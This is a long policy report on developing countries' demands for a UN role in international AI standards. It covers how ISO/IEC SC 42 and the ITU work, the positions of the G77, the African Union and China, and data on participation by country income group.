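# Developing countries' demands for a United Nations role in AI standards

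## Who writes international AI standards, and what could a UN role mean?

An international standard is a technical specification or management procedure that an international body agrees on and publishes. Most international AI standards come from two organisations in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Neither is part of the United Nations, and poorer countries take little part in their work. Developing countries, which negotiate at the UN through the Group of 77 and China (G77), have asked for more say over AI standards and a central role for the UN in AI governance, as has the African Union.

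The demand that the UN lead AI governance is often confused with the demand that a UN body write AI standards. A government may want the UN to lead the political discussion and still accept ISO and IEC drafting the technical texts. Or it may want the drafting moved to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, which already writes some AI standards.

### What a standard is and how it comes to bind

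ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is a 51-page standard on AI management systems that ISO/IEC (2023) published on 18 December 2023 and sell. It covers how an organisation runs its AI and sets no accuracy score for a model to reach. According to *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, a guide from IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, an organisation seeking a certificate must identify which internal and external issues affect its AI, what interested parties expect, and whether it acts as provider, producer, user or partner. The ISO/IEC scope statement covers any organisation that provides or uses AI, whatever its size, so a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool and the firm that sells it could both apply the standard.

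The document does not oblige either of them to do so. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* The experts reported that some companies had begun to use 42001, but that take-up of international AI standards was generally low. One reason they gave was competition from industry consortia and government AI institutes, which publish guidance on much the same questions.

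Legislators can make a standard compulsory by citing it in a law. It then becomes what trade lawyers call a technical regulation, as the World Bank's *International Standards Development Organizations* explains. The EU's AI Act works less directly, because a company that follows the relevant European standards, written by CEN and CENELEC, is presumed to comply with the Act. Many of those standards derive from ISO and IEC texts, Roberts and Ziosi point out, so an ISO or IEC vote can affect what a Kenyan developer must do to sell in the EU. SIST's *Information technology* (2026), a catalogue entry from Slovenia's standards body, lists ISO/IEC 42001 as a European and Slovenian standard. That listing alone does not create the presumption, which applies only to standards whose references the European Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal.

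Buyers can get a similar result by contract. A ministry that accepts bids only from suppliers certified to 42001 makes the standard compulsory for anyone who wants its business, without new legislation. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (Barrett, 2024), a report for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, recommends writing international standards into procurement rules to spread their use across a region. Large private buyers sometimes impose standards on their suppliers too. Roberts and Ziosi expect this pressure to be weaker in AI, because companies in so many sectors use the same models that no single buyer has much influence over the developers.

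Trade law may matter more for a country that writes few standards of its own. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments should base their technical regulations on international standards where these exist. A regulation that follows one is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, while a government that departs from one may have to defend its choice. Article 2.4 contains a broad exception, since a government may set a standard aside if it would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, and countries do diverge in practice. The agreement also covers goods but not services, so it is uncertain how far it applies to AI delivered online. Still, trade rules have drawn poorer countries towards ISO before. World Bank data show that membership among low- and middle-income countries rose markedly in 1993, as governments prepared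 for the WTO's creation.

The agreement does not name the bodies whose standards count as international. Instead, a WTO committee has adopted six principles for judging them: transparency; openness; impartiality and consensus; effectiveness and relevance; coherence; and a "development dimension". ISO/IEC (2026) reproduce these principles at the front of their common rulebook, the Directives. Under the development dimension, standards bodies should take account of the constraints that keep developing countries from participating effectively. These countries' complaints about their absence from ISO and IEC therefore have some basis in trade rules as well as in fairness.

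### Members, votes and money

ISO and IEC are non-governmental federations, but their members can be private or governmental. ISO admits one national standards body per country, and companies and individuals cannot join. IEC consists of national committees, which numbered 89 in 2024. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which represents the United States, is a private non-profit, while China's representative, as Barrett notes, is a state body under the country's cabinet.

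What a country may do in ISO depends on its category of membership, of which ISO has three:

- Full members, of which there are 130, vote on standards and policy, and may sell and adopt ISO standards at home.
- Correspondent members, 39 in number, attend technical and policy meetings as observers without a vote. They too may sell and adopt the standards.
- Subscriber members, only four, keep up with ISO's work but take no part in developing standards, and do not sell or adopt them.

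Each membership category has its own fee. These fees and sales of standards support ISO's central secretariat, which accounts for only part of the cost of a standard. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the cost also includes spending by national bodies, travel, and the time of the experts who draft the standard. Employers usually pay much of this. Barrett gives the example of an American company with specialists in London, Frankfurt, Singapore and Sydney, which could pay for its staff to sit in several national delegations at once. Counting the countries represented therefore understates the influence of large firms, and nobody publishes a count of participants by employer.

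A joint subcommittee that ISO and IEC created in 2017, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), is responsible for AI standards. ANSI provides the secretariat, and an American, Wael William Diab, chairs it until the end of 2027. The chair and secretariat must set aside their national positions, and the chair has no vote. Each country has one vote, even if separate organisations represent it in ISO and IEC. Each national body chooses whether to be a participating member (P-member) or an observer (O-member). P-members must vote on every formal question and contribute to meetings. O-members receive the documents and may comment and attend meetings. A P-member that misses a required ballot gets a reminder, and if it doesn't give a satisfactory answer within four weeks, it becomes an observer for at least a year.

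Unlike ISO, the ITU has governments as its members, so a developing country's telecoms ministry has a seat by right. In ISO, the same country depends on whatever standards body it has, and on the category of membership that body can afford. The ITU's standards sector includes 193 states, more than 800 companies and other organisations, and over 150 academic institutions. Delegates from all three draft the texts in study groups, and both states and companies have rights of comment and approval. Governments choose how much they contribute to the agency's funding, and companies pay annual fees. Drafts often pass without a ballot because, under the procedure the ITU uses most, a draft is approved if nobody comments within a month of its circulation, according to Barrett.

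### From proposal to national vote

ISO/IEC 42001 took a little over four years to develop. According to a history from ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the parent committee for information technology, SC 42 set up an advisory group on the idea in Tokyo in October 2019 and approved a study justifying the project in April 2020. In October 2020 it approved a project plan and gave the work to its working group 1. The standard was published 38 months later.

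A similar proposal today would go through the single rulebook that took effect on 5 October 2026 (ISO, 2026). A national body, the subcommittee's secretariat or certain outside organisations can make the proposal. The proposer names a project leader and supplies a first draft or at least an outline. P-members then have 12 weeks to vote, or eight if the chair shortens the ballot. Two-thirds of those voting must agree and, in a committee with 17 or more P-members, at least five of the countries in favour must also commit experts. A widely supported proposal can therefore fail if too few countries can spare people to work on it.

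The working group drafts the text. P-members appoint most of its experts, who act as individuals rather than representatives of their countries. Observer countries cannot appoint any. Once the experts agree on a draft, the whole committee has at least eight weeks to comment, and the chair judges whether there is consensus. Consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned. The leadership must try to resolve such opposition but need not succeed, and the objectors have no veto.

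Countries outside the committee first get a vote at the enquiry stage, a 12-week ballot on the draft. All full members may vote, and P-members must. The draft passes if two-thirds of the P-members voting are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. For example, if 40 P-members and 30 other countries vote, the draft needs at least 27 P-members in favour and fails if 18 or more of the 70 countries vote against. If the draft passes but still needs technical changes, the revised text goes to a final six-week ballot with the same thresholds, and no further technical changes are allowed.

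Outsiders acting together could therefore stop a standard. But abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments, so if a national body has nobody able to write such comments, its no vote would not count. National bodies have equal votes, but much of the influence still lies with the people who write the draft.

### The G77 and the African Union

The G77 dates from 1964, when 77 developing countries issued a joint declaration at the end of the first UN Conference on Trade and Development. It has kept its name but now has 134 members by its own count. One member country chairs the group for a year, and the post rotates among Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean. The chair's diplomats work through a draft with the other delegations until no member objects, then speak or negotiate for the whole group. A G77 statement carries great weight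 in the General Assembly because it represents so many countries, but its wording tends to be general because it has to suit both countries with large technology industries and countries with hardly any.

The Group of 77 lists China as a member, but Beijing describes itself as a supporter and not a member, which is why joint statements go out in the name of "the Group of 77 and China". China is also much more involved in ISO than most of the group. Barrett found that it was a participating member of 763 ISO committees and subcommittees in 2024, more than any major Western power, and a Chinese official convenes one of SC 42's working groups. China can pursue its aims inside ISO and IEC as well as at the UN, while many other countries in the group realistically have only the UN.

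The African Union is a more formal body than the G77. It has 55 member states, a commission in Addis Ababa that prepares policy, a council of ministers, and an assembly of heads of state that decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. Every African member of the UN also belongs to the G77, so an African position can become part of a G77 one. Neither organisation has a vote in ISO, where each country votes through its own standards body. The African Union is also not on ISO's list of outside organisations accredited to SC 42, although the European Commission is.

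### Four meanings of a UN role

When a government calls for a UN role in AI standards, it may mean that a UN body should write them. The ITU already does this, mostly for AI in telecommunications networks, with standards such as Y.3176. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two UN agencies run jointly, is a larger precedent. It sets international food standards that governments use in their own regulations. Giving the ITU a comparable role in AI would mean either duplicating SC 42's work or taking some of it away.

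Coordination would be a much smaller role. The UN would help the existing bodies divide up the work and avoid contradicting each other, while each kept its own members and procedures. ISO, IEC and the ITU do some of this as equals in a partnership called the World Standards Cooperation. UN agencies also take part in SC 42. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's industrial development agency have category A liaison status there, which lets them attend meetings, nominate experts and propose new standards, but not vote.

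Political direction means that governments use the UN to set goals for AI standards, such as protecting human rights or suiting countries with little computing power, and leave the drafting to others. Two examples are the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement that UN members adopted in September 2024, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. These goals make it into a published standard only if national bodies and their experts choose to act on them, because ISO and IEC do not answer to the General Assembly.

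The UN can also help poorer countries take part, wherever the drafting happens. The ITU pays for delegates to attend its meetings, provides interpretation, and trains newcomers in how standards work, according to the World Bank. ISO also has a sponsorship programme for developing countries, so this help does not have to come from the UN. A country could accept it from either organisation without taking a side on who should write the standards.

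## What have the G77 and the African Union asked for?

The G77 wants the UN to have a central role in AI governance and developing countries to take a greater part in setting standards. In six statements on the Global Dialogue, from January 2025 to July 2026, it never asked for a UN body to replace ISO and IEC. It mentioned technical standards in only two of the six and gave far more attention to finance, skills and access to technology. In its AI strategy, the African Union plans for African countries to adopt technical standards and seeks more influence over global AI rules, but it does little to connect the two aims.

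### The G77 before May 2026

AI was a minor topic when the Group of 77's leaders met in Kampala in January 2024. In the technology passage of their *Third South Summit Outcome Document*, they urged other countries and UN bodies to narrow digital divides, and at the end of the list they asked for more ethical, reliable and equitable development and use of AI. They mentioned standards only when discussing digital public infrastructure (shared systems such as digital identity and payments), which they thought countries could build on open standards. A month later, in UN negotiations, the group called for all countries to take a full and equal part in decisions on international AI governance.

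The Group of 77's foreign ministers were more specific about the UN. Their *Ministerial Declaration* of 27 September 2024 said developing countries should take part in AI governance, decision-making and "norm setting, with the United Nations at its center". They argued that this would improve cooperation on capacity-building, and asked developed countries to provide investment and long-term finance for it.

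"Norm setting" could include technical standards, but it probably means political rule-making. The ministers also used the term when they asked for more say in the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, neither of which writes standards like ISO's. They used it again for the UN's role in governing the world economy in the Group of 77's *Ministerial Declaration* of September 2025.

In 2024, the ministers included standards, along with open-source software and AI models, among the "digital public goods" that people can freely use and adapt. ISO and IEC sell ISO/IEC 42001, so it would not qualify, but the ministers did not mention this.

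Diplomats evidently carry text over from one declaration to the next, so a recurring phrase is better evidence of a standing position than of a new decision. For example, days after UN members had adopted a global digital compact, the same ministers looked forward to the development of one, in words nearly identical to those of the Kampala document.

The Compact provided for an annual Global Dialogue under UN auspices, as the Group of 77 noted in a statement on the wider Pact for the Future. In January 2025, when governments began to negotiate how the Dialogue and a new scientific panel on AI would work, Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 (2025), asked for a "strong intergovernmental foundation" so that governments' priorities would be central to the results. A year later the Group of 77 (2026) repeated this and added that discussions of AI governance had to come with adequate finance, capacity-building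 and technology transfer. It did not mention technical standards either time. Its preference for putting governments in charge differs from the practice of ISO and IEC, where many members are private bodies, although the group did not make this comparison.

By April 2026 governments were discussing the agenda for the Dialogue. The Group of 77 (2026) wanted time to discuss the UN's central role and equitable participation in AI governance, and complained that the draft left out a proposed Global Fund on AI. It also asked about travel support and interpretation, and wanted the organisers to avoid simultaneous sessions because many G77 delegations are small. Every developing country in the UN had a right to attend, but the group still worried about who would be able to go. Moving standards work to a UN body would not by itself solve that problem.

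### Standards in the May 2026 statements

El Salvador and Estonia, which co-chaired the Global Dialogue, held preparatory sessions in New York on the four clusters of topics in its agenda. The session on 8 May covered AI's social, economic and cultural effects and the gap in AI capabilities between rich and poor countries. Speaking through Uruguay, the Group of 77 (2026) insisted that AI governance rest on multilateral cooperation, with the UN in a central role. It also demanded "a strong and effective voice" for developing countries in shaping global AI norms, standards and regulation, and meaningful participation in standard-setting.

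The group listed these demands together but did not say that the UN should set the standards. A government that wants the ITU to write more standards could support this wording, and so could one that only wants money to send engineers to SC 42. Since every member had to accept the text, the group may have deliberately left open which body should set the standards, though nothing in the statement shows this.

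The group also called any approach unacceptable if it sidelines multilateral processes or excludes most of the world's population. This criticism fits small groups of rich countries, such as the G7, better than it fits ISO and IEC, because ISO formally excludes few countries.

The group also argued that voluntary approaches alone cannot deal with systemic risks. ISO and IEC standards are voluntary by default, so better representation in those bodies would not be enough to satisfy the group. It wanted safeguards against discrimination, exclusion and other harms, but did not say whether these should come from a treaty, national laws or something else.

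Most of the speech was about resources. The group wanted affordable access to data, computing power and foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that other developers build on. It asked for technology transfer on fair terms and support for research, broadband and public institutions. It objected to measures that restrict the flow of technology but named no country. Such measures would include export controls on advanced chips. It also warned that AI trained mainly on a few languages could weaken other languages.

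Five days later the group was more cautious about standards. The session on 13 May covered trustworthy AI, human rights, oversight and interoperability (making different countries' rules work together). The Group of 77 (2026) supported interoperability but rejected a single model of AI governance. It did not want cooperation to "impose standards that many countries may lack the capacity to implement".

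In the same passage it called for developing countries to take a larger part in standard-setting and technical discussions, so that AI systems reflect different societies, cultures and languages. For example, a standard for testing speech recognition could require separate results for each language or accept a single average, which could hide poor performance in Wolof or Quechua. An expert who works with speakers of those languages would be more likely to notice this problem.

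Participation would not remove the worry about capacity, however. An engineer from Dakar could help write an excellent standard that few firms there can afford to follow, because it requires expensive tests or auditors flown in from Europe. Those firms would need money and local institutions, or the freedom to depart from the standard. Buyers and trade rules can make even a voluntary standard hard to avoid, so the word "impose" can be apt.

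On 13 May, the group said it hoped the Global Dialogue would lead to partnerships that could involve developing countries more in building and using AI. It did not connect standard-setting with the UN. A donor could meet part of the group's demand for participation by paying for delegates to attend SC 42 meetings, without changing who writes the standards.

### The turn to finance and capacity-building

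Speaking for the Group of 77 (2026) at the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July, Uruguay named four priorities: permanent capacity-building, voluntary financing for it, a Dialogue that leads to practical projects, and more coherent work across the UN. It did not mention technical standards. It said the group would judge success by whether more developing countries gained access to knowledge, infrastructure, finance, technology and partnerships.

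The Group of 77 called the UN the "most legitimate and inclusive forum" for cooperation on AI. The group's *Ministerial Declaration* (2024) had used almost the same description when discussing development goals and financial reform. This time the group was clearer about what the UN should do. The scientific panel would supply evidence, governments would give political direction through the Dialogue, and UN agencies would help turn both into practical support. The group thanked the ITU for leading the secretariat jointly with UNESCO and praised the ITU's expertise and help for member states, but did not ask the agency to write AI standards.

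It also didn't ask for any new institution to do so. The group considered the UN's structure for AI governance complete and wanted to move on to implementation. This doesn't prove the group had dropped its May demands, since a speech to the whole Dialogue had less room for technical matters than a session on interoperability. But standards were not among the four subjects it put first.

The table compares the texts. The G77 does not itself distinguish the four possible UN roles, so the last column is an interpretation.

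| Date and occasion | Technical standards for AI? | UN role sought |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, South Summit | No; open standards for digital public infrastructure only | Help for poorer countries |
| September 2024, ministers' declaration | No, unless "norm setting" includes them | Political direction and help |
| January 2025, talks on creating the Dialogue | No | Political direction |
| January 2026, first consultations on the Dialogue | No | Political direction and help |
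| April 2026, consultations on the agenda | No | Political direction and help |
| 8 May 2026, preparatory session | Yes: a strong voice and participation | Central role in governance; none specified for standards |
| 13 May 2026, preparatory session | Yes: participation, and no imposed standards | Forum for partnerships; none specified for standards |
| July 2026, Global Dialogue | No | Political direction and help |

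### The African Union's strategy

The African Union's council of ministers adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) in Accra in July 2024. The strategy runs from 2025 to 2030 and has 15 action areas. The eleventh is adopting and implementing technical standards to make AI systems safe and secure across the continent.

It is unclear how African governments should do this. The planned actions in the chapter on safety and security are an expert group on AI and peace, awareness-raising, a centre of excellence, stronger cybersecurity and an annual conference. None of them involves choosing or writing a technical standard, or checking that anyone follows it.

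The Union is somewhat more concrete in its chapter on regulation. It wants standards for public procurement, practical standards to guide developers, and independent national institutions to enforce standards "as they emerge". Procurement standards may be the quickest to introduce, since they need no new law. But the Union does not say in these plans whether African countries should adopt ISO and IEC standards, write their own or adapt existing ones.

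In *The role of standards in Africa's AI strategy*, Serwano argues for adopting international standards because they would help 54 countries build systems that work across borders and help African start-ups compete abroad. Serwano recommends ISO/IEC 42001 because it can accommodate different principles and values, which is plausible for a management standard. Serwano is an AI consulting manager at BSI, the British national standards body, which has a commercial interest in the spread of standards. Serwano does not discuss whether Africans should help write the standards, or the cost of implementing them, which worried the G77 in May 2026.

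The African Union's complaint about global AI rules is similar to the G77's. The Union finds that developed countries host most of the discussions and that Africa has little presence in them. Travel is expensive, information about meetings is hard to find, and some technical discussions require specialist training. The Union lists 12 forums where governments negotiate or cooperate on AI, including the UN, UNESCO, the ITU, the G7 and the World Bank. ISO and IEC are not on the list, although many of the same obstacles would apply there.

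The African Union proposes mainly diplomatic remedies. Its commission would coordinate Africa's participation, and governments would agree on common positions before major meetings and bid to host some of them. The Union also wants training for diplomats, technology ministry officials and its own political leaders, who could strengthen African delegations at the General Assembly or the ITU. For SC 42, a country also needs engineers and a working national standards body, but the Union's plans for training negotiators do not mention standards bodies.

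The African Union also stops short of the G77's demand for a central UN role. It wants global governance to be more inclusive and accessible, and plans to pursue this through both the UN and its G20 seat. It already relies on UN help, since UNESCO gave technical support for its strategy. The Union plans to review the strategy in 2027 and start the core projects in 2028, so it still has time to add detail on standards.

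### China and the BRICS countries

China has linked the UN to technical standards more directly than the rest of the group. Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, endorsed the UN as the "main channel" for global AI governance at the launch of the Global Dialogue. In the same sentence, Ma offered to work with other countries to coordinate development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, in order to gradually build a governance framework and standards with broad consensus.

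This is closer to a call for coordination than a call for a UN body to write standards. Ma did not say who would publish the common set, and governments could work towards it through ISO and IEC, the ITU or bilateral agreements. China has less reason than most developing countries to abandon ISO, where it is already very active.

China is also creating its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in July 2025. Ma presented it as an answer to calls from developing countries and a complement to the Global Dialogue. A year later, ten days after the Dialogue closed in Geneva, President Xi Jinping gave the keynote speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) in Shanghai to an audience that included the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand. China can therefore promote its ideas on AI in several places at once, and the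 UN could have a central role without being the only forum.

Other large developing countries have backed the UN in more general terms. In September 2025, the foreign ministers of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, met in New York with India as chair. They called for representative AI governance under the UN, with meaningful participation by developing countries and respect for national policies and sovereignty, according to SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025). This is close to the G77's position, but a joint statement includes only what all its signatories could accept, and India and South Africa might still disagree with China about how much standards work should happen at the ITU.

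### A "South-led" alternative

Civil society groups in developing countries have gone well beyond what their governments ask for. Before the Global Dialogue met in July 2026, two networks, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, issued a joint statement calling for a "South-led AI paradigm". Lean (2026), in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, describes its main demands:

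- a worldwide moratorium on selling or using AI that poses a high risk to human rights, such as remote biometric recognition, social scoring and autonomous weapons;
- rapid adoption of a proposed UN treaty on human rights abuses by companies, with provisions for AI;
- a public computing facility that researchers in developing countries could use;
- greater obligations for rich countries than for poor ones.

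The networks also differ from the G77 over who holds power in AI. On 8 May the G77 and China attributed the concentration of AI resources to a few countries and corporations "mainly from the North". CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026) reports that the networks blamed a handful of American and Chinese corporations, which they said control more than 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity. At least among consumers, the American share of the market is much larger than the Chinese one. Lean cites an analysis by the think-tank RAND that gave American models about 93% of visits to the main language-model sites in August 2025 and Chinese models about 6%.

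Lean reports no demand about standards bodies. The networks' most far-reaching proposals, the moratorium and the treaty, would require governments to agree on binding law, which ISO and IEC cannot make.

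## Why do few developing countries take part in ISO and IEC work, and is the ITU easier to enter?

Most developing countries take part in some ISO and IEC work, but the poorer ones typically sit on only a few committees and send few people. The main reason is probably that they have too few specialists whose employers will pay them to spend months on standards. Every member government has a seat at the ITU, and developing countries have used theirs to put AI on the agency's agenda and to win more training. They probably have less influence over the technical drafts. Chinese companies made more than half of the contributions to ITU telecoms standards in 2021.

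### Participation by income group

The World Bank and ISO surveyed national standards bodies between March and June 2025. Of ISO's 173 members, 116 replied, but only 13 of the 24 in low-income countries did. The low-income category is narrow and excludes Kenya, India and Nigeria, which are all lower-middle-income. In 2024, most bodies at every income level took part in at least one ISO or IEC committee: 62% of those in low-income countries, 86% in lower-middle-income, 94% in upper-middle-income and 90% in high-income ones. The income groups differed far more in how many committees their bodies joined and how many people they sent.

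| Income group | Bodies that replied | ISO/IEC committees, average (median) | Delegates to ISO plenaries, average (median) | Delegates per committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 of 24 | 20 (3) | 9 (1) | 0.45 |
| Lower-middle | 28 of 42 | 41 (5) | 14 (3) | 0.34 |
| Upper-middle | 34 of 47 | 125 (48) | 65 (5) | 0.52 |
| High | 41 of 60 | 228 (70) | 525 (58) | 2.3 |

On average, a standards body in a high-income country sits on 11 times as many committees as one in a low-income country and sends 58 times as many delegates to plenary meetings. The last column divides average delegates by average committees. For low-income countries the result is 0.45, which suggests that they often belong to a committee without sending anyone to its plenary.

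That ratio is only a rough guide. The committee count includes joint work with IEC, while the delegate count covers only ISO plenaries. Some committees may not have met in 2024, and a person who attended three plenaries may be counted three times. The delegate figures also leave out the working groups, where experts do the drafting.

The averages are also a poor guide to a typical country. Half of the low-income bodies sat on three committees or fewer and sent one delegate or nobody. Among high-income countries the median was 58 delegates, about a ninth of the average, so a few very large delegations account for much of the gap. Participation in the poorest countries may be even lower than the survey shows, since a standards body with hardly any staff is less likely to respond.

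The World Bank also says that low-income countries participate in 7% of ISO's technical committees and high-income countries in 84%. It seems to have calculated these percentages by dividing the two averages by ISO's 270 technical committees. If the averages also count subcommittees, of which ISO has another 509, both percentages are too high, but the ratio between them would be the same.

Low-income countries make up 1.4% of the countries on ISO's committees for information technology, graphics and photography, the lowest share in any of the 16 sectors the World Bank compared. Their share is 13.1% in food and agriculture. Poor countries tend to join committees that deal with simpler products, which are often the products they export.

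### Membership of SC 42

SC 42 has a broader membership than most committees. Roberts and Ziosi counted 45 participating members and 25 observers, and one of their interviewees called AI the most diverse standards process they had worked on. ISO has only 60 members from high-income countries, so at least ten of SC 42's 70 members, and probably more, come from poorer ones. These totals do not show how many members are African, or how many developing countries are only observers, which cannot appoint experts to draft standards.

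If SC 42 had the same income mix as other information technology committees, its 45 participating members would include about 39 high-income countries and fewer than one low-income country. This estimate is pessimistic because the subcommittee is broad.

Membership figures also overstate how much developing countries take part. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that countries in the Global North sent far larger delegations and spoke more, while members from the Global South often abstained. ISO does not publish voting records that would confirm this. If the interviewees are right, some developing countries fulfil their formal duties in SC 42 without affecting the result, because abstentions are not counted.

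### What keeps countries out

Fees are probably not the largest barrier, though they are the most obvious. Five of the 13 low-income bodies in the World Bank survey were already paying for ISO membership but took part in no committees. A lower fee might help some countries move up to full membership, but it would not give them anyone to send to committees.

Travel is expensive, and ISO has responded with online meetings and a sponsorship programme that pays for experts from eligible developing countries to attend meetings linked to national priorities. The record of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's core standards, suggests that these measures will not be enough. Anyone may take part in the IETF, and it makes decisions by email, partly to save on travel. Yet 80% of its 7,831 participants in 2024 came from Europe and North America.

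Expert time is harder to pay for than flights. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. ISO standards take 18 to 36 months to develop, so a first project could be nearly over by then. Another interviewee said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. An engineer at a small firm in Kampala is likely to have closer to five hours than 80.

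The make-up of delegations points to the same problem. In high-income countries, 57% of delegates work for companies and 13% for the national standards body. In low-income countries, 20% work for companies and 49% for the standards body. A standards official can follow the procedure and cast a vote, but may know much less about testing a language model than an engineer who does it for a living.

Many national standards bodies also have little technical infrastructure or industry to support them. The World Bank Group's *Who Writes the Rules?* reports that participants at a meeting with ISO in Geneva called for investment in laboratories, testing facilities and accreditation, which firms need to put standards into practice. When few firms in a country use a standard, few people there have a practical reason to improve it.

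There is less evidence that language and price are barriers. ISO and IEC have three official languages, English, French and Russian, and Barrett suggests live translation to bring in experts who speak none of them. The use of French helps much of West and Central Africa, but not speakers of Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese. The price of standards is mainly a problem for the firms that must follow them, since committee members receive the drafts anyway. Price may still limit participation, because engineers who have never been able to afford a standard are unlikely to volunteer to write one.

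To widen participation, Roberts and Ziosi recommend small, continued grants for experts from the Global South. They also recommend better training, because their interviewees rarely mentioned ISO's existing courses as useful. The US standards agency NIST and Britain's AI Standards Hub have invited a wider public to comment on early drafts. Some civil society groups doubted that commenting would give them real influence, and the same doubt applies to countries that do not take part in the drafting.

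The World Bank Group describes a longer route, "adapt, align, author". A country first adapts standards that are too demanding for its firms, then aligns with them as its capacity grows, and eventually helps write them. This fits the G77's worry in May 2026 about standards its members cannot afford to implement. A country on this route could spend years following AI standards before it helps write one.

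More participants could slow the work. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees complained that new arrivals reopened questions the group had nearly settled. However, the World Bank found that each additional country on a committee was associated with only about three more days of development time. On that basis, twenty more countries would add two months, a small addition to the more than four years that ISO/IEC 42001 took.

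### What wider participation would and would not fix

Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees included standards writers, standards users and people at rival institutions. They thought ISO, IEC and the ITU had strong reputations, sound procedures and a record of producing standards that companies adopt, but were slow and poorly suited to moral questions. Roberts and Ziosi studied the case of fairness in large language models, so their findings may apply less well to narrower technical subjects.

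Fairness standards show why it matters that few developing countries take part. Under the US "four-fifths rule", an employer may face suspicion of discrimination if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most favoured group. One interviewee said that applying a standard based on this rule would be illegal in Britain. If two rich countries with related legal systems differ this much, a committee with few African or Asian experts can easily overlook how a fairness test would work elsewhere. Moving the committee to the UN would bring in more governments, but they would still have to settle disagreements about fairness.

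Roberts and Ziosi conclude that the traditional bodies should concentrate on well-understood problems and let industry consortia and government AI institutes write the detailed, fast-changing tests. That may be faster, but most developing countries have no seat in those consortia or institutes, and gaining more influence in SC 42 would not give them one.

Low participation isn't always a sign of exclusion. Interviewees said OpenAI was largely absent from the formal standards bodies because it had no tradition of taking part and little incentive to start. Some developing countries may also have decided, reasonably, that they have better uses for their few AI specialists.

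### China's rise within ISO and IEC

China did not need a UN body to become influential in standards. According to Barrett, it held 21 leadership posts in ISO in 1998 and 373 in 2023, counting committee secretariats and working group convenors. The number of ISO committees and subcommittees it participates in also grew by nearly two-thirds in about two decades. At IEC it participates in 195 of 216 committees and subcommittees, although it holds only 15 secretariats, compared with Germany's 38.

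China's example is good evidence that the rules of ISO and IEC do not bar developing countries from power, but few other developing countries could follow it. China has huge manufacturing companies and has offered them subsidies or tax credits for sending experts and proposals. Huawei and other Chinese firms also began by hiring experienced Western standards specialists.

Developing countries other than China have gained little. Countries outside both China and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, held 1% of ISO leadership posts in 1998 and 4.5% in 2023, with hardly any growth in the last decade of that period. Their share of IEC secretariats fell from 2% to 1% between 2012 and 2024. These figures are an imperfect measure of developing countries' role, since Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica belong to both the OECD and the G77 group of developing countries.

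India, which ranks third in the world for scientific and engineering articles, had 24 leadership posts at ISO in 2024 and none at the IEC. Having many researchers evidently does not lead to standards posts unless companies or the government nominate people.

### Is the ITU fairer?

Attendance is much higher at the ITU. Its November 2025 development conference in Baku had 160 member states taking part, according to ITU's *World Telecommunication Development Conference 2025 (WTDC-25) Provisional Final Report* (2025). People from Saudi Arabia, Fiji, Uruguay and Nigeria chaired four of the five committees and working groups that did the detailed work, and a Hungarian chaired the fifth. Developing countries hold a far smaller share of leadership posts in ISO.

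But the Baku conference is a two-week meeting that sets priorities for the ITU's development work, not its standards sector. A better comparison would use the standards sector's study groups, where engineers draft the standards.

Company contributions to those groups reflect less well on the ITU. Barrett cites research showing that Chinese companies made 4% of annual contributions to ITU telecoms standards in 2002 and 55% in 2021. Everyone else, including the large American, European, Japanese and Korean firms, made the remaining 45%. In a separate study for the US government, participants complained that "low-quality proposals" were swamping ITU groups. American companies have an interest in saying so, but if they leave, the ITU's standards will be less widely used.

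The case for the UN rests largely on equal votes, but ISO also gives each full member one vote, and most ITU technical drafts pass without a ballot. Equal voting helps developing countries most with elections and with resolutions on what the agency should do. When states elected the ITU secretary-general in Doha in November 2026, for example, Fiji's vote counted as much as Germany's. Doreen Bogdan-Martin won 164 of the 173 votes cast, according to Pham's *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*.

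Governments can also combine their votes. African governments submitted joint proposals through the African Telecommunications Union, their regional telecoms body, before the ITU's standardization assembly in New Delhi in October 2024. The union's *African Common Proposals for the work of the Assembly* (2024) lists the countries supporting each proposal. Joint proposals let a small telecoms ministry support a text it could not have prepared alone.

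A former staff member of the International Atomic Energy Agency, writing in Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, doubts that such seats achieve much. Senior officials from developing countries had seats in that agency's decision-making, but their countries often lacked the scientists to make use of the decisions. This is one person's experience in another field, but it fits the World Bank's finding that company employees make up a much smaller share of delegations from poor countries.

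The objection applies more to drafting standards than to politics. A delegation needs someone who understands a speech recognition test to improve it, but many poor countries have diplomats who can demand training or stop a resolution that would harm their interests. The ITU is therefore easier to enter than ISO and IEC, and its general direction is easier to influence, but there is little evidence that developing countries other than China write more of its technical standards.

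### How far the ITU's AI mandate has grown

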